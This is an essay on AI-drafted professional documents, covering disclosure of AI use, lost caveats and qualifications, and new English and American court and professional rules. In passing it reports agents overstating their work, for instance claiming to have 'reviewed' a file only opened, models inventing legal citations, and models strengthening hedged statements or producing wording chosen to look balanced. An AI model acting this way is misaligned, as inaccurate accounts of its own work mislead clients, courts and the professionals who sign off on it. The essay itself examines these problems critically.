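An AI agent could easily be better than a person at disclosing what a document search left out. Suppose a solicitor tells an agent to search 400 documents for evidence of when a breach occurred, and the agent can't read 20 of the scans. The log lists all 20, so the letter to the client can say that the search left them out. A tired trainee might skip the same 20 and forget to mention it.

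This is a good objection to the second step of the argument, but it covers only the agent's own work. The log won't include the solicitor's phone call to the supplier or her visit to the warehouse. It may also show that the agent opened the contract but not whether the agent noticed it was a deed. Agents tend to overrate their own work. It would be safer to have ordinary software copy the list of files from the log than to have the model describe its work, because the model could easily write that it "reviewed" a file it had only opened.

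The letter also has to say correctly who did the work. "I have read 380 documents" is false if the agent read them. Experts in English civil cases already have to say who carried out the tests they use, and a family court judge suggested in 2026 that a similar duty in family cases could cover work done with AI.

Records also help when a person does most of the work. The Academy of Experts, a professional body for expert witnesses, advises experts in its *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) to write down why they used AI, how they used its output and what problems they had. For riskier uses, such as generating analysis, it advises them to keep the prompts as well. An expert who did all this would have most of what she needs to describe the AI's part in her report, but she would still have to write down her own part.

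### Standard wording in human documents

People also copy qualifications. For years, American tax advisers put the same penalty notice on nearly every email, and auditing standards dictate much of the wording of an audit opinion. So it may seem unfair to criticize a model for copying wording.

Copying standard wording is fine if the author has decided that it applies. An auditor writes the set phrase "except for the possible effects of" only after failing to get specific evidence. When a model writes a limitation because reports of that type usually have one at that point, or a surveyor pastes in last year's paragraph without reading it, nobody has decided that the wording applies. Such pasting is probably common, and nobody seems to have measured whether AI drafts contain more unconsidered qualifications than human ones.

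The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks the problem is unique to AI, but model drafts do seem worse in one way. Experienced readers recognize traditional boilerplate and skip it. A model can fit the stock phrase to the case, as in "Given the limited resolution of the scanned delivery note, a degree of caution is appropriate." This reads as though somebody had checked the resolution, when the model may only have seen the word "scan" in the brief.

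### Whether the signer's review cures the draft

A professional who checks and signs a draft is responsible for the opinion in it, whoever typed it. Many professionals would say that a careful reading is therefore enough, but this is less convincing when it comes to accuracy, because a reviewer can catch a false sentence more easily than a missing one. An examiner who reads "After careful examination of the delivery note" will probably agree, since she was careful, and nothing in the sentence will remind her that she saw only a scan.

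A recent English case shows how badly a review can fail. In *Cornwall County Council v M*, which a judge heard in Truro in September 2026, an independent social worker had written five assessments of parents and relatives who might care for three children. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) reports that her first assessment didn't mention AI. In the second, she answered questions about it by saying she had used Microsoft's Copilot in a limited way and not for her professional analysis. She also said she had reviewed her reports and took full responsibility for them.

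Her later reports still contained remarks that Copilot had apparently addressed to her. According to one, the new version was "more likely to withstand cross-examination" because it separated facts, analysis and recommendation "without overstating the evidence". According to another, the wording kept "the tone balanced and analytical".

These remarks are all about how the text would come across. A model asked for balance can produce balanced wording without any more information about the family, and a reader would take that wording as a sign that the social worker had weighed the evidence. Separating facts from analysis is still good practice, and the assessments may have been fair. The judge had no significant objection to the social worker using Copilot for transcription, grammar and spelling, but he found that AI had influenced a significant part of her evidence, and he couldn't give it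 much weight.

This is only one case, and most experts would surely have spotted the stray remarks. We can't infer from it how often reviewers miss subtler faults, such as an unstated assumption.

Professional bodies disagree about whether reviewing an AI-written report is enough to make it acceptable. The Academy of Experts treats a report written entirely or mostly by AI as a clear breach of duty, "even if edited afterwards". An article from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors quotes a less strict view, that an expert shouldn't submit an AI-written report without reviewing it to make sure it reflects her personal and honest opinion. This implies that such a review could be enough.

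I think the stricter rule is right for the opinion itself and too strict for everything else. If a model describes the history of a dispute, the expert can check the description against the file. But she has nothing to check an opinion against unless she has already formed her own. If she reads the model's confident "June 2021" before she has studied the digit, she may never find out what she would have thought without it. So (2026) reports in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* that Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, similarly told a conference of experts that the key risk at a philosophical level is the erosion of independent judgment.

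As a simple precaution, the examiner can write one line on each of the seven things that authors should disclose under professional rules, from how sure she is to who is responsible for the opinion, before she opens the draft. She can then compare the draft with her list instead of searching it for missing sentences. The list also records her opinion before the model can influence it.

### Doubts that have no number

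Some professional doubts would be hard to put on such a list, let alone express as a percentage, as *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix et al., 2025) argues. One of its examples is a doctor who wonders whether it is appropriate to document possible domestic abuse in a patient's notes. She could estimate the chance that abuse took place, but that wouldn't settle whether she should write it down. The note might help protect the patient, or it might endanger her if her partner reads it.

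Delacroix and colleagues want professions to work out together how AI systems should express doubts of this kind, instead of leaving developers to optimise a score. They offer an argument but no experiment, so they can't show that the results would be better. They do identify something that calibration can't measure, because no later outcome would prove the doctor's hesitation right or wrong.

In the Cornwall case, for example, the children's guardian, who represented their interests, supported the council's care plans but wanted a commitment to keep considering whether relatives abroad could look after any of the children. Her reservation was about keeping that question open, so an estimate of the chance that such a placement would succeed wouldn't have expressed it. A model could put the reservation into words only if she had told it what was troubling her.

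### Evidence from professional drafting

Plenty of evidence shows that models give wrong answers about professional subjects without signalling doubt, but there is much less evidence on what happens to caveats when a professional edits and signs a document that a model drafted.

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study in law, tested models on specific questions about American federal court cases. The models gave false answers at least 58% of the time and were poor at predicting their own errors. Those models are long out of date. In a vendor's 2026 test, 49 of 52 wrong legal answers contained no sign of doubt. Vendors often publish such tests to sell a product, so this is weak evidence about models in general, though it fits what independent researchers have found in other subjects.

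Invented cases have also reached courts and tribunals. The Academy of Experts lists nine fictitious decisions in one tax case from 2023, 18 in one High Court matter from 2025, and five in another that year. A made-up citation is an extreme form of unqualified assertion because it looks exactly like a real one. These are only the incidents that somebody caught, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is. But each time, someone filed a document without even looking up the citations, which takes a minute and is much quicker than finding a missing assumption.

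Experts have had similar trouble. In the American case of *Kohls v Ellison*, an expert witness used AI to draft his report and accidentally submitted misinformation to the court. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) cites that case and a November 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses, in which 20% had used AI in that role. The share has probably risen since. Kennedys' *AI and the expectations for expert witnesses* reports that 89% of those surveyed wanted specific guidance. Bond Solon, which ran the survey, trains expert witnesses and so benefits from demand for guidance.

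In medicine, a 2026 study of 29 clinical vignettes found that models were strong on final diagnoses but gave narrow lists of alternatives. A colleague who takes over a patient needs the medical note to say what else the illness could be, especially if the first treatment fails, but a note with only the right diagnosis will often look complete. The closest evidence on lost hedges is the June 2026 test in which models' summaries often made uncertain diagnoses sound definite. No doctor edited those summaries, so the test doesn't show how many of the lost hedges a doctor would restore before signing.

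Council social workers use an AI tool to record and transcribe meetings. The tool tends to fill in gaps, and the original recordings aren't kept, according to the Transparency Project's summary of research by JUSTICE, a law reform charity. If a mother said "I think he was home by six" and the note reads "He was home by six", nobody can restore the hedge months later, when the social worker gives evidence and may not remember the meeting.

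There seem to be no published studies of whether AI-drafted audit papers or consultancy reports retain hedges and limitations. No one seems to have given professionals the same file, asked some to write from scratch and others to edit an AI draft, and counted the missing disclosures in each group. The argument about AI-drafted qualifications therefore rests mostly on reasoning, one court case and studies of models working alone.

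### New rules for English courts

Until recently, English civil courts had no specific rules on experts' use of AI. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, began to change this with a consultation in February 2026 and published its final recommendations in late October. The recommendations cover documents prepared for court and treat witnesses, experts and lawyers differently.

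Witnesses of fact, who describe what they saw or did, would have to declare that no AI tool generated or influenced the substance of their statement. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) explains that the working group wanted to ensure the evidence is in the witness's own words. The Civil Justice Council's earlier proposal listed what this would rule out, including using AI for "strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" what the witness said. That wording would protect hedges. If a driver says "I think I delivered it in June" and a model changes this to "I delivered it in June", the model has strengthened his evidence.

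Experts may use AI for substantive work, but the Civil Justice Council wants to require them to declare it. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the declaration would apply where AI has generated or influenced the substance of a report, and should contain enough information for others to scrutinise the evidence. According to the Expert Witness Institute, the Council also wants to add good practice on AI to the 2014 guidance for experts.

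Lawyers would not have to make a general declaration about AI use in their pleadings and written arguments, or name the tools they used. The Civil Justice Council gave several reasons in February. A named lawyer already takes professional responsibility for these documents, and AI is becoming so integrated into legal software that it may soon be hard to tell when a lawyer has used it. A declaration could also lead to more questions and delays, and naming a tool might suggest that responsibility had shifted from the lawyer to the tool. The law firm Reed Smith notes that by June the consultation had found a strong consensus that existing professional duties were enough. This consensus is not very surprising, because most of those duties fall on lawyers, who would also have had to make the declarations.

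It still makes sense to treat lawyers and experts differently. If a lawyer's written argument leaves out an exception to a rule, the other side can find it by reading the same statutes and cases. But nobody can tell from an expert's report that she never saw the original note unless she says so. The court therefore needs to know more about how she reached her opinion.

The committee that writes the court rules has yet to adopt these recommendations. Mrs Justice Smith, who helped lead the work on the report, told experts in November 2026 not to wait. According to So, she expects the declaration to cover the method, confirm that AI was appropriate for the purpose and, in exceptional cases, identify the tool. She also advised experts to discuss any planned use with their solicitors first, and warned that those who don't properly disclose their use of AI could face searching questions in cross-examination.

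The proposals don't protect the client who asked how long they have to sue, because a solicitor's letter of advice is not a court document. If a model drafted "You have six years" and the solicitor signed it, the client has to rely on the solicitor's ordinary professional duties.

### Lawyers' advice, surveys and audits

American lawyers have had national guidance on generative AI since July 2024, when the American Bar Association issued *Formal Opinion 512*. The opinion is advisory and applies existing duties, such as competence, confidentiality and supervision, to these tools. How much a lawyer must check the output depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may also have to tell the client about using AI, for example if the client asks or if the output will influence a significant decision in the case.

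The opinion is stricter about confidential information. Before a lawyer enters it into a tool that learns from what users type, the client must give informed consent, and a boilerplate clause in the engagement letter is not enough. This rule is sensible because a client can't weigh a risk that nobody has explained. The Association didn't apply the same reasoning to the lawyer's advice, where a boilerplate limitation can mislead the client just as easily.

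Some critics object to the opinion's guidance on fees, which suggests that lawyers may have to charge less when AI saves them time. The opinion's flexible duty to check AI output is a bigger weakness for clients who need to know the limits of the advice they receive. A lawyer who believes a tool is reliable can justify a lighter review, and lawyers will tend to believe this if the tool gives no warning of its errors.

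Some American courts are much more demanding about filings. One federal judge in Pennsylvania requires anyone who uses generative AI to identify the tool and the passages it wrote, and to certify that every citation is accurate. That would catch an invented case, but it wouldn't catch a draft that wrongly says "You have six years to bring this claim, under section 5 of the *Limitation Act 1980*" when the contract is a deed. The citation is genuine, so a lawyer could truthfully certify it.

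According to RICS, a global professional standard on the responsible use of AI took effect for surveyors on 9 March 2026. The Financial Reporting Council's 2025 audit guidance concentrates on how firms should use and document AI tools. The rules on modified opinions don't depend on who drafted the report. An auditor who lacks evidence about the inventory still has to say so, even if a model's draft includes the normal-looking phrase "we have obtained sufficient appropriate evidence".

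### Whether declaring AI use helps

Merely declaring that AI helped write a report does almost nothing to supply its missing qualifications. Like a disclaimer, the declaration applies equally to the sound parts and the doubtful ones. A reader who learns that AI drafted the examiner's first paragraph still doesn't know that the examiner saw only a scan.

An expert's use of AI may draw attention away from what matters. A barrister with an hour to cross-examine an examiner could spend it on the examiner's software instead of the faint mark her colleagues disagree about. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an American trial in which an expert's use of ChatGPT to help create his report became a problem in its own right.

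A declaration can also lower trust in the whole document, as first-person hedges seemed to do for the AI's answers in the experiment with medical questions. Sometimes the loss of trust is appropriate, as it probably was in the Cornwall case, where the judge couldn't tell how much of the analysis was the social worker's own. But experts who expect it have a reason to describe their use of AI as narrowly as they can.

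The declaration is much more useful if it describes the work. Suppose the examiner writes, "An AI tool extracted the dates from 400 emails. I checked 50 of them, chosen at random, against the originals and found no errors." The court can then see what was and wasn't checked, and judge how far to rely on the dates. If 20 of the 400 were wrong, a random check of 50 would miss all 20 only about 6% of the time. A single wrong date could still easily be missed, so if the case depends on one email, the examiner should check that email herself.

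The proposed English rule allows declarations like this, since it calls for enough detail to scrutinise the evidence, but experts may not provide that detail. Like the American tax advisers, they could soon settle on a standard sentence, such as "I used AI to assist with drafting and have verified the output," which would satisfy a hurried solicitor but give the court very little information. Some reports should not need the sentence, because the Civil Justice Council exempts spelling, transcription and other administrative uses. But as AI does more of the substantive work, the sentence could appear on nearly all reports, and courts would then have little reason to read it.
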